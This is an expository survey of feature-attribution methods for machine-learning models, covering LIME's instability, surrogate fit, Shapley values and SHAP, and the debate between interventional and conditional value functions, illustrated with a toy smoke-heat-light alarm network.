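A text with 30 distinct words has more than a billion possible masks. LIME samples a few thousand at random, so a second run on the same input gives somewhat different coefficients. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this variation by running LIME repeatedly on one image, with the same patches each time, and averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of runs.

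The size of the problem varies with the data:

- Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compared coefficient lists from repeated runs on eight tabular datasets. The average similarity was at least 0.98 on every dataset, where 1 means the same proportions between coefficients.
- Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, explained 250 predictions from census data with LIME's fitting procedure. Drawing a fresh sample from the same pool of similar records changed the top feature in 8% of cases.
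- *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the ten most important patches, over ten runs on each of 100 images.
- *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) concerns models that make predictions from sequences of events. LIME was less stable on datasets with longer sequences. The correlation between length and stability was −0.66 for a neural network and −0.16 for a tree-based model.

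Taking more samples makes LIME's coefficients more stable, but it is unclear how many are enough. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the sample grows. The sample size their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling that number multiplies the required size by 512. The required size also includes a factor of about 10⁶⁹ at the default width. The proof therefore can't show that the default of 5,000 samples is enough. Fixing the random seed would make every run identical, but the result would still depend on an arbitrary choice of samples.

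Long documents make sampling much harder. With a 6,000-word contract and 1,000 samples, a word-level fit can have more coefficients than observations, so many different formulas match the samples equally well. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) narrows the text first. A small language model searches for the most relevant paragraphs, then for the most relevant sentences within them. LIME then queries the large model, deleting words only in the selected passages and keeping the rest of the document fixed.

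They tested the result by removing the highest-ranked words and measuring how far the model's probability for its original answer fell, averaged over the removal of 1 to 100 words. On yes/no questions about contracts, with GPT-4o as the large model, the average fall was 0 for ordinary LIME with 1,000 samples and 0.481 for Focus-LIME. A version without the small model had an average fall of 0.489, so the improvement comes from narrowing the text, and the small model mainly saves expensive queries. On film reviews averaging 228 words, narrowing improved the score by only 11.4%. Focus-LIME can't give credit to words outside the selected passages, so a mistake in the first stage carries over into the explanation.

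### Altered inputs unlike real data

LIME's copies can be inputs that the model would never receive in use. When Burger used LIME's own sampling for the census data, a detector trained on real records flagged 35.9% of the samples as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real records left out of its training. Only 0.2% of the samples were physically impossible. In a related test, a simpler method that adds random noise to every numerical column made 73% of records impossible, mostly by turning capital gains or losses negative. LIME's linear formula also matched the model less closely on real neighbouring records when it was fitted to LIME's own samples (squared error 0.0172) than when it was fitted to resampled real records (0.0064). The two kinds of sample differ in several ways, including how widely they are spread, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from unrealistic combinations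 of values.

Deleting words often leaves broken text, and a classifier trained on normal sentences may respond to the damage. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use a language model to fill each gap so that the sentence stays fluent, leaving the other words unchanged. Half of the 20 copies of each text are meant to preserve the predicted class and half to change it. They explained 150 predictions by BERT classifiers and measured how well the word scores picked out the words that people had marked as important. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is what random scores would achieve.

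| Task | LIME | Free paraphrasing | Integrated gradients | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.510 | 0.439 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.480 | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.391 | 0.540 | 0.598 |

The gain is largest for grammar, where deletion is least informative because removing words from an ungrammatical sentence usually leaves it ungrammatical. Free paraphrasing, which changes many things at once, does worse than controlled filling on all three tasks.

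However, agreement with human annotators tests whether an explanation is plausible. If a classifier relies on words that no person would mark, a faithful explanation should disagree with the annotators. When LIME-LLM tries to change the class, it also tends to mask words that seem important beforehand, such as strong sentiment words. Its sampling therefore reflects an expectation about which words matter, and human annotators are likely to share that expectation.

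Filling the patches LIME removes with realistic image content doesn't necessarily make it more stable. In *Inpainting Insights*, two variants that do this had average agreements between runs of 0.852 and 0.723, compared with 0.889 for ordinary LIME.

### How well the surrogate fits

An explanation can be stable and still describe the model badly, because a linear formula can miss a curve in the same way on every run. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect imitation and 0 for a formula that always gives the average score. For linear LIME applied to a neural network, R² ranged from 0.243 on images of digits to 0.886 on diabetes data, although the explanations hardly varied between runs.

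The fit also depends on where someone measures it. Burger trained a small neural network on two-dimensional data and fitted simple surrogates around 50 points near its decision boundary. These were logistic regressions on random samples, not LIME itself. The average squared error was 0.0536 over the whole sampled neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the points being explained. Only 4.3% of the samples fell in that inner region, so they had little influence on the average. Burger also computes a skill score, which compares the surrogate's error with that of a constant prediction:

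Skill = 1 − (surrogate's error / constant's error)

The surrogates' average skill was 0.742 overall but 0.258 near the points they were supposed to describe. Burger recommends testing a surrogate on fresh samples, both near the input and across the wider neighbourhood.

The raw error alone can be a misleading measure of fit. For the alarm, reducing w from 1 to 0.25 lowers the weighted average squared error from 0.0625 to 0.0256, but R² also falls, from 0.67 to 0.33. A narrow kernel puts almost all of the weight on copies with a score of 1, so a constant already predicts well and the surrogate improves on it less.

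Two formulas can imitate a model about equally well and still differ on which feature matters most. In the census experiment, Burger shuffled the columns of the sampled records, which broke the relationships between features. The top feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, but the error on real neighbouring records stayed almost the same, between 0.0064 and 0.0066.

### Nonlinear surrogates

If a straight line fits badly, a more flexible surrogate may do better. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) presents HF-LIME, which uses splines (straight segments joined at bends) and samples directly from the neighbourhood of the input instead of sampling widely and reweighting. On five tabular datasets and three types of classifier, HF-LIME reduced the typical error by an average of 64.8% compared with LIME. An earlier method, LEMON, keeps the linear surrogate and changes only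 the sampling. It achieved a 47% reduction, so a large part of the improvement comes from better sampling. In a few settings LEMON was more accurate than HF-LIME. With a neural network on breast cancer data and LIME's default width, for example, the typical errors were 0.985 for LIME, 0.287 for HF-LIME and 0.228 for LEMON. A formula that always answered 0.5 would have done better than LIME there, because it could never be wrong about a probability by more than 0.5.

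Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replace LIME's linear surrogate with a neural decision tree, which uses gradual splits instead of yes/no ones. The tree fitted better on seven of their eight datasets. On California house prices, for example, R² rose from 0.297 to 0.960. The exception was house prices in Ames, Iowa, where R² fell from 0.865 to 0.713. The tree's explanations also varied more between runs, with an average similarity of 0.816 on the digit images, compared with 0.980 for linear LIME.

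A nonlinear surrogate is also harder to turn into one number per feature. For the alarm, adding a single term for smoke and heat together gives a perfect fit on all eight masks, whatever the value of w:

g = smoke + heat − (smoke × heat)

But the −1 in the last term is a joint effect of the pair, so anyone who wants a separate number for smoke must decide how much of it to assign to smoke. Shapley values divide such joint effects by a fixed rule. Sarpong and Commey note that an unpenalised linear fit also produces Shapley values if it weights the masks in one particular way, which differs from the weighting in LIME's kernel.

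## Shapley values: dividing the output among the features

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as the people and the rise in the score from the baseline to the input as the gain.

### Sharing a joint gain

Suppose Ann can earn 20 euros alone, Ben can earn 40 alone, and together they earn 100. Their separate earnings add up to 60, so they need a way to share the other 40. Shapley's solution adds the players one at a time and credits each with the resulting increase in earnings. If Ann starts, she gets 20 and Ben gets 80. If Ben starts, he gets 40 and Ann gets 60. Their Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 40 for Ann and 60 for Ben. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as "his expected marginal worth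 to a coalition formed at random".

The calculation needs to know what every possible group would earn. The *value function* v supplies this, so v(S) is the gain of group S. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that lacks i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of players in the group. The last bracket is the amount that i adds to S. The players in S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, the remaining players can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and all n players can arrive in n! orders. The fraction is therefore the share of orders in which exactly the players in S come before i.

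### Four axioms and one solution

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole gain. For attributions, this is completeness.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- *Null player*: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if the same players take part in two games, each player's share of the combined gain is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

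These axioms allow only one solution because every game splits in exactly one way into simpler games, each of which pays a fixed sum, possibly negative, when all the members of a particular group are present. Ann and Ben's game splits into one that pays 20 euros if Ann is present, one that pays 40 if Ben is present, and one that pays 40 if both are present. In each simple game, players outside the group get nothing because they are null players, the members get equal shares by symmetry, and those shares add up to the game's fixed sum by efficiency. By additivity, Ann then gets 20 + 20 = 40 euros and Ben gets 40 + 20 = 60.

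### The alarm

For the three-input network, let v(S) be the score when the sensors in S keep their readings of 1 and the others read 0. Three sensors can join in six orders:

| Order of adding the sensors | Smoke | Heat | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, heat, light | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoke, light, heat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Light, smoke, heat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat, smoke, light | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Heat, light, smoke | 0 | 1 | 0 |
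| Light, heat, smoke | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Smoke adds 1 to the output whenever it comes before heat, which happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2. The formula smoke + heat − (smoke × heat), which matches the alarm exactly, gives the same result. Smoke and heat each have a coefficient of 1, and each is assigned half of the −1 on their product, which leaves 1/2 for each.

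Integrated gradients also gave (1/2, 1/2, 0), but the two methods can disagree. In the warm kitchen, where heat normally reads 0.5, the baseline score is 0.5. Raising either smoke or heat to 1 brings the score to 1, and raising the other then adds nothing. Smoke and heat therefore have Shapley values of 1/4 each, whereas integrated gradients gave them 1/3 and 1/6. The results differ because Shapley values depend only on scores with each sensor at either its baseline or its actual reading, while integrated gradients depend on the readings in between, where smoke changes twice as fast as heat.

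### Fair payouts and explanations

Rules for a fair payout are not obviously the right rules for explaining a model. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to individual predictions in 2010, argued that the axioms together ensure that any effect a feature has on the output appears in its contribution. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) quotes and disputes this claim.

Shapley values can fail as explanations by giving 0 to features that affect the output. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two switches match and 0 when they differ, and we explain the output at (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the baseline. Turning on one switch lowers the output from 1 to 0, and turning on the other raises it back to 1. Each switch contributes −1 when it comes first and +1 when it comes second, so both Shapley values are 0. Yet flipping either switch at (1, 1) would change the output. *Refutation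 of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs classifiers in which a decisive feature also gets 0, while a feature that plays no part in explaining the prediction gets the largest absolute value.

A Shapley value of 0 doesn't mean that a feature has no influence. The calculation is still defensible, because the score is the same at the baseline and at the input, so there is nothing to divide between the two switches.

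Additivity is also open to question. *Feature Importance* (2023), which concerns the importance of variables in statistical models, argues that there is no reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact, and asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. For a single prediction, it means that adding the feature raises the score by 7.2 on average over all orders. But the feature may not raise the score by that amount in any order. Smoke's value in the alarm example is 1/2, although adding smoke always raises the score by either 0 or 1. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more generally that the game doesn't match the purposes for which people want explanations, and advises using Shapley values only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

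To support the axioms, Lundberg and Lee (2017) tested in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* whether people divide credit in the same way. Participants in an online study read about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned 5 dollars, because only the best score counted. Either of the first two men could have earned the first 4 dollars, so the Shapley value splits those equally between them and gives the fifth to the first man, which makes 3, 2 and 0 dollars. In this task and one about a sickness score, people's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with the other methods compared, including DeepLIFT. However, the study asked people to assign credit, which is the problem the Shapley value was designed to solve, so it doesn't show that people who want to understand a model are looking for a division of credit.

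### SHAP

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is the framework that Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper. It starts from a general form of explanation, an additive formula with one term per feature:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₙz′ₙ

Here z′ is a mask of the kind LIME uses. LIME, DeepLIFT and four other methods produce explanations of this form. Lundberg and Lee require three properties. *Local accuracy* is another name for completeness. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the original input must get an attribution of 0. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution to every subset rises or stays the same, the feature's attribution must not fall.

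They concluded that Shapley values are the only attributions with all three properties, and that symmetry needs no separate mention, but symmetry does have to be required separately. Take a rule that always adds smoke first, then heat, then light. For the alarm, it gives the attributions (1, 0, 0), which have the correct sum. It is also consistent, because smoke's attribution is a single contribution, which can't fall if all of smoke's contributions rise or stay the same. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) and van Batenburg's *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) both give counterexamples of this kind. Van Batenburg also proves that the Shapley values are again the only solution once symmetry is added and the conditions apply only to features present in the input. The correction makes little practical difference, since few people would want an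 attribution that depends on how the features are numbered.

SHAP usually fills in absent features from a set of background data instead of setting them to 0, and different ways of doing so give different Shapley values. For a linear model whose features are independent, the result is simple:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

The taxi trip of 3 kilometres and 40 minutes costs 30 euros. If the average trip is 5 kilometres and 20 minutes, the average fare is 24 euros. The Shapley value is then 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 for distance and 0.5 × (40 − 20) = 10 for time, which add up to the 6-euro difference between the two fares. Although a longer distance always raises the fare, distance has a negative value here because this trip is shorter than average.

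### The weighting that turns LIME into Shapley values

Since LIME's surrogate has the additive form, a suitable weighting of the masks should make its regression return Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found that weighting. If k of the n features are present in a mask, its weight is

π(z′) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

C(n, k) is the number of masks with k features present. The regression uses every mask and has no penalty for complexity. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty mask and the full mask, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both.

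We can check this on smoke and heat alone. The score is 0 with neither sensor, so φ₀ = 0. It is 1 with both, so the two coefficients must sum to 1. Each of the two remaining masks has one sensor present, a score of 1, and a weight of 1/(2 × 1 × 1) = 1/2. The regression therefore minimises

½(1 − φ_smoke)² + ½(1 − φ_heat)²

Coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 give an error of 0.29. The error is lowest, at 0.25, when both coefficients are 1/2, the same solution as before.

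LIME's weighting doesn't require the surrogate to match the model exactly when every feature is absent or every feature is present. At w = 0.25, its surrogate for the alarm estimates a score of 0.64 with every sensor off, when the true score is 0, and 1.04 with every sensor on. The Shapley kernel is also symmetric, unlike LIME's. With ten features, it gives a weight of 0.1 to a mask with one feature present or one feature absent, and about 0.0014 to a mask with five present.

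The choice can even change the sign of an attribution. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, explained a decision tree that used ten features and found that LIME's kernel reversed the sign of some of the effects.

### The cost and ways to reduce it

An exact calculation needs the score for every subset of features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Three sensors have 8 subsets, ten features have 1,024, twenty have about a million and thirty have about a billion. If absent features are filled in from background data, each subset needs a prediction for every background record.

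Averaging the contributions over a random sample of orders reduces the computation. For n features, each order takes n + 1 evaluations. Pairing each order with its reverse reduces the variation in the averages. For the alarm, a single pair gives the exact answer, because smoke comes before heat in one order and after it in the other.

KernelSHAP samples masks and fits the weighted regression to them. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, it gave more accurate estimates than sampling feature orders with the same number of model evaluations. Sarpong and Commey note that the regression gives exact Shapley values when it uses all masks, but that using only a sample introduces bias and random variation. According to *Shapley Values* (2025), the random error falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

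*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) proves that a number of samples proportional to n(log n)⁴ is enough for KernelSHAP's error to follow a predictable pattern. This number grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ, but the result leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give a sample size for a particular model. A practical alternative is to keep sampling until the estimates are precise enough. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) stops when the largest standard error is small relative to the spread of the estimated values.

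Other methods use the structure of the model. TreeSHAP, for decision trees, works through the leaves instead of all the subsets of features, which avoids the exponential running time. It doesn't apply to neural networks.

Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for small components of the network and combines them layer by layer with DeepLIFT's backward pass. This is fast, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* points out that the results depend on how the network is arranged as well as on the function it computes, so the axioms no longer hold for the network as a whole. In the warm kitchen, Deep SHAP gives smoke 1/3 and heat 1/6, the same as integrated gradients, although the exact Shapley values are 1/4 each.

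One can also train a second model to predict Shapley values directly. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this for text classifiers and reports accurate estimates after training on 5,000 examples. Each new explanation then takes little compute, but every classifier needs its own training set of Shapley values, which must first be computed by a slower method.

### Words and passages in a prompt

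The amount of computation is a more serious problem for language models, because evaluating a single subset can mean generating a whole answer. These models also usually sample each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, studied how this randomness affects the axioms. They gave GPT-4.1 mini lists of symptoms, asked for the most likely disease, and treated each symptom as a feature. The value of a subset was the similarity between the model's answer to that subset and its answer to the full prompt. In the Shapley formula, a subset's value appears as the "with" term for one feature and the "without" term for another. If the model generates a new answer each time, these terms no longer cancel, and the attributions may not sum to the correct total.

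Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the efficiency property and reduces the number of calls for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model look less random than it is, because the explanation then uses only one answer per subset.

They also tested a shortcut that computes Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring features, with all other features present, and averages over the windows. With a window of three features, a ten-feature prompt needs at most 64 calls. But the method violates efficiency and symmetry. For the alarm, a window of two sensors first covers smoke and heat, which get 1/2 each. It then covers heat and light with smoke already on, so both get 0. The averages are 1/2 for smoke, 1/4 for heat and 0 for light. Heat gets half as much as smoke only because it is in the middle of the list.

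With many features, even a large experiment tests only a small fraction of the possible subsets for each input. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) measured how adding any of 100 adjectives to a prompt affected whether a model answered multiple-choice questions correctly. He sampled 200 subsets for each of 285 questions, which took 57,000 calls per model. He reports that a few adjectives had most of the influence, but this fits some models much better than others. If all 100 adjectives were equally influential, any ten would account for 10% of the total impact. The top ten accounted for 28.9% in Llama-3-70B but only 13.0% in Phi-3.

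When Malmqvist repeated the experiment on a second set of questions, each model's two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.002 for Phi-3 and 0.019 for Llama-3-70B). He concludes that which words are influential depends on the task. Noisy estimates would also push these correlations towards zero, and he acknowledges that the estimates were noisier for adjectives in the middle of the ranking.

Using whole passages as features keeps the number of features small. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) divides credit among the sources that an AI search engine retrieves, with the aim of paying their publishers. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. For any one point, a group of sources is worth as much as its highest-rated member. This is the same game as the one with the three men who earned 5 dollars, so sorting the ratings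 gives exact Shapley values without trying every subset.

On one set of questions, MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens needed for the full calculation, and KernelSHAP needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to reach similar agreement with human judgements of which sources were relevant. MaxShapley uses fewer tokens because it changes the value function. Its results reflect a language model's ratings of how well each source supports the answer, and don't measure how the answer would have changed without that source.

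Removing one part of the prompt at a time takes less computation than calculating Shapley values. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the effect of removing each token with even less computation. If the model's output meets a stability condition, the number of model calls depends on the error the user will accept, not on the length of the prompt. But if two sources in the prompt contain the same fact, removing only one may barely change the output.

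Explaining a long answer can also require a separate calculation for each generated token. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes this for models that take both images and text. It keeps the generated answer fixed and computes Shapley values at each position. This could show that a model relies on the image for its first few words and on general language patterns after that, which an attribution at one position would miss.

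### Error in the estimates

Two runs of SHAP can explain the same prediction differently. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that refuses an applicant a loan with high confidence. In one run, the top three features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run, with the same model and applicant, the top three were savings, the checking account and credit history.

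They repeated explanations on four tabular datasets, drawing a new set of 100 background records each time. Disagreement was widespread and persisted for confident predictions. Three of the datasets had ten features or fewer, so KernelSHAP's limit of 1,024 subsets covered every subset. For those datasets, when the model was held fixed, the explanations disagreed because each new set of background records slightly changed the value function. Sampling more subsets would not have helped.

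Hwang and colleagues also found that the usual measure of distance between two lists of attributions could be small even when the top features had changed. This happens when several features have similar attributions, because a small change can then reorder them. Replacing the background records with a few cluster averages made the runs more alike, but the results could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. Repeating an explanation would show how much it varies, but this is slow. On a credit dataset, one set of explanations for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single GPU.

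Uncertainty also affects rankings of features for a whole dataset, which analysts often obtain by averaging the absolute SHAP values over many inputs. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, developed confidence intervals for this average. They replaced the absolute value with a smooth curve that approaches it as the amount of data grows, because standard statistical methods fail at the absolute value's sharp corner at 0. Their intervals apply to the relationship between the features and the real outcome, estimated from data, not to the predictions of one particular network.

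## What it means for a feature to be absent

A neural network needs a number for every input, so it can't run with a feature missing. To find the value of a group of features, the software keeps their actual numbers and replaces the rest with other numbers. The value function sets the rule for choosing the replacements, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as often the most consequential modelling choice in the method.

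### Three ways to fill the gap

Let S be the group of known features. Three value functions are common:

- *Fixed baseline*: the absent features take their values from one reference input, and v(S) is the resulting score.
- *Interventional*: the absent features take their values from background records, regardless of what the known features are, and v(S) is the average score. Some papers call this rule "marginal".
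- *Conditional*: v(S) is the average score over only those records that match the known features.

To compare them on the three-input network, suppose that in the alarm's past data light always equals smoke, heat is independent of both, and each sensor is on half the time. Four records (smoke, heat, light) are then equally common: (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The alarm sounds in three of them, so its average score is 3/4. For the prediction at (1, 1, 1), the values are:

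| Known sensors | Fixed baseline of zero | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Light only | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Any group with smoke or heat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/8, 1/8, 0) | (1/12, 1/12, 1/12) |

The interventional rule combines a light reading of 1 with the smoke and heat readings from all four records, so the average stays at 3/4. Smoke adds 1/4 if it comes before heat, which happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/8. The conditional rule keeps only the records with light on, and smoke is also on in those records, so the average is 1. Whichever sensor comes first adds 1/4 and the other two add nothing. Each sensor comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/12.

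The first two attributions differ only in size, because one divides a rise from 0 to 1 and the other a rise from 3/4 to 1. The conditional rule, however, assigns a third of the credit to a sensor that has no effect on the network's output.

### The case for the interventional rule

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider it a mistake to credit a feature that the model ignores. Their simplest example is a model that outputs x1 and ignores x2, on data where the two are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 equally often. When both are 1, the conditional rule gives x2 a Shapley value of 1/4, half of the total credit, while the interventional rule gives it 0.

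The null player axiom applies to the game v, not to the model f, so it does not rule out the conditional result. In the conditional game for the alarm, light is not a null player, because learning that light is on raises the expected score from 3/4 to 1. Conditional Shapley values can therefore satisfy the axioms and still give credit to a feature the model never uses, although users usually want such a feature to get zero credit.

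Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between observing a value and setting it, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Someone who observes that light is on can infer that smoke is on, but setting the light input to 1 doesn't change the smoke input. Janzing and colleagues also distinguish a feature of the real object from the number that a user feeds to the algorithm. Only that number affects the output, so its effect should be measured by setting it and drawing the other inputs from their usual joint distribution. This requires no knowledge of how smoke and light affect each other in the world.

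Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by averaging the model's output over the absent features, conditional on the known ones, but KernelSHAP draws the absent features without regard to the known ones. They justified this as an approximation that assumes the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is what SHAP should compute, so a more accurate estimate of the conditional values would make SHAP worse.

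*The many Shapley values for model explanation* found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on records of 442 patients. Of its ten features, the model gave nonzero weights only to body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven, while fixed-baseline values gave them zero. An auditor checking whether a model uses a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude from the conditional values that it does.

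The paper also shows that a feature's conditional attribution can fall as the feature increases, even when the increase raises the score. One example is f = 100x + y, where the only inputs are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally likely. The average score is about 67.3. At (1, 0), y's conditional attribution is about 16.1, because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1. At (1, 1), it is about −7.9. With x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 therefore raises the score by 1 but lowers y's attribution by 24.

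### The case for the conditional rule

The interventional rule has a different weakness, which is that it can query the network on inputs that never occur in the data. To find the value of smoke alone, it combines smoke = 1 with light readings from all records, so half of its queries have smoke on and light off, a combination no record contains. These queries do no harm here because the alarm ignores light, but other networks can behave strangely on such inputs.

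Suppose a modified alarm adds 1 to its score whenever smoke is on and light is off, an impossible combination. Its output matches the original's on every real record, but its interventional Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) are (3/8, 1/8, −1/4) instead of (1/8, 1/8, 0). The conditional values stay at 1/12 each because computing them never requires running the alarm on that combination.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives a more realistic case, in which an analyst adds a third feature equal to the product of the first two. Filling in the third feature separately almost always breaks this relationship. The network has learned little about such inputs, but its outputs there still affect the explanation. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real records but behave differently on the artificial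 ones KernelSHAP uses, so the models looked fair in the explanations.

Sensitivity to unseen combinations can be useful, for example to an engineer who is testing the modified alarm and would want to know about its odd response to smoke in the dark. The conditional rule can't distinguish networks that differ only on inputs outside the data. It would also give (1/12, 1/12, 1/12) for an alarm that reads light instead of smoke, since the two sensors always agree in the data. *InstaSHAP* (2025) nevertheless chooses the conditional rule, arguing that the other two rules overemphasise the model's algebraic structure at the expense of the statistical structure.

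Conditional values can also reveal proxies. A lender's model might ignore race but rely on an applicant's neighbourhood, which can be a close substitute for race. If race is one of the features in the explanation, the interventional rule gives it zero, while the conditional rule gives it credit because race helps predict the neighbourhood. This credit is useful to an auditor looking for indirect discrimination, but it doesn't show by itself whether the model uses race directly or through a proxy.

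Experiments haven't settled the dispute, because each side measures error against its own definition. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) took the conditional values as the truth. In a simulation with a linear model of three features, KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but all the methods that modelled dependence beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models, but took the truth to be each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly the interventional value for a linear model. The conditional estimates had larger errors by that measure.

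### Matching records, copied features and causes

The conditional rule is also harder to compute. It requires the distribution of the absent features for every set of known ones, and real data rarely contain enough matching records to estimate it. In the extreme case, no other record shares any exact value with the input. Once the first feature is known, the input is the only matching record, so that feature gets all the credit in that order. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same Shapley value, whatever the model does. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* points out that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would have this effect.

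One remedy is to accept records that nearly match, but this requires choosing how close a match must be. Aas and colleagues weight records by their distance from the input, and also try fitting a normal distribution to the features. Weighting worked well when few features were known, and the normal distribution worked well when many were, so they used weighting for up to three known features and the normal distribution for more. A poor fit can distort the explanation even if the network is simple.

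Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst lists. Without light, smoke and heat get 1/8 each. Adding light to the list lowers heat's value to 1/12, although heat is independent of light and the network hasn't changed. Smoke and its copy, light, now get 1/6 together, more than the 1/8 smoke got alone. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* warns that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore produce different values. It calls the choice between the two rules a "catch-22".

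*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another rule, which accounts for causal links between features in the real world. The interventional rule above, despite its name, ignores those links and intervenes only on the model's inputs. Under the causal rule, the alarm's values depend on why light and smoke agree. If smoke causes the light, or a fire causes both, switching on the light wouldn't produce smoke, and the values are (1/8, 1/8, 0). If light caused smoke, they would be 1/12 each. The causal rule avoids treating every correlation as an influence, but the analyst has to know the causal structure.

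Researchers disagree about which rule is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional rule has become standard, whereas Whitehouse and colleagues report that the interventional rule dominates recent work and the most widely used software. Lundberg later favoured the interventional rule, but *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, warns that interventional values can mislead when features are strongly dependent.

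The interventional rule is better for finding out which inputs the network uses, since it never credits an unused one, while the conditional rule is appropriate for finding out what a reading indicates about the likely output. A chart of Shapley values doesn't show which rule produced it, so Sarpong and Commey recommend that every paper name the rule it used.

### Irrelevant features with higher scores

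Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues argue that the usual value functions are flawed even when the features are independent. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to a set of features that guarantees the prediction and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. For the alarm at (1, 1, 1), smoke alone guarantees a score of 1, and so does heat alone, so both are relevant and light is irrelevant.

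*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gave early examples of Shapley values that contradict relevance, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that functions which rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one exist for any number of yes/no features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with just two features:

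| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |

The prediction to explain is the 1 at (1, 1). As long as x1 = 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. Knowing x1 = 1 raises it to 1, and knowing x2 = 1 instead raises it to 5/4. The contributions are then:

- x1 adds 1/4 when it comes first and −1/4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.
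- x2 adds 1/2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4.

The interventional and conditional rules agree here because the features are independent. A fixed baseline of (0, 0) doesn't solve the problem either, since it gives 1/2 to x1 and 1 to x2.

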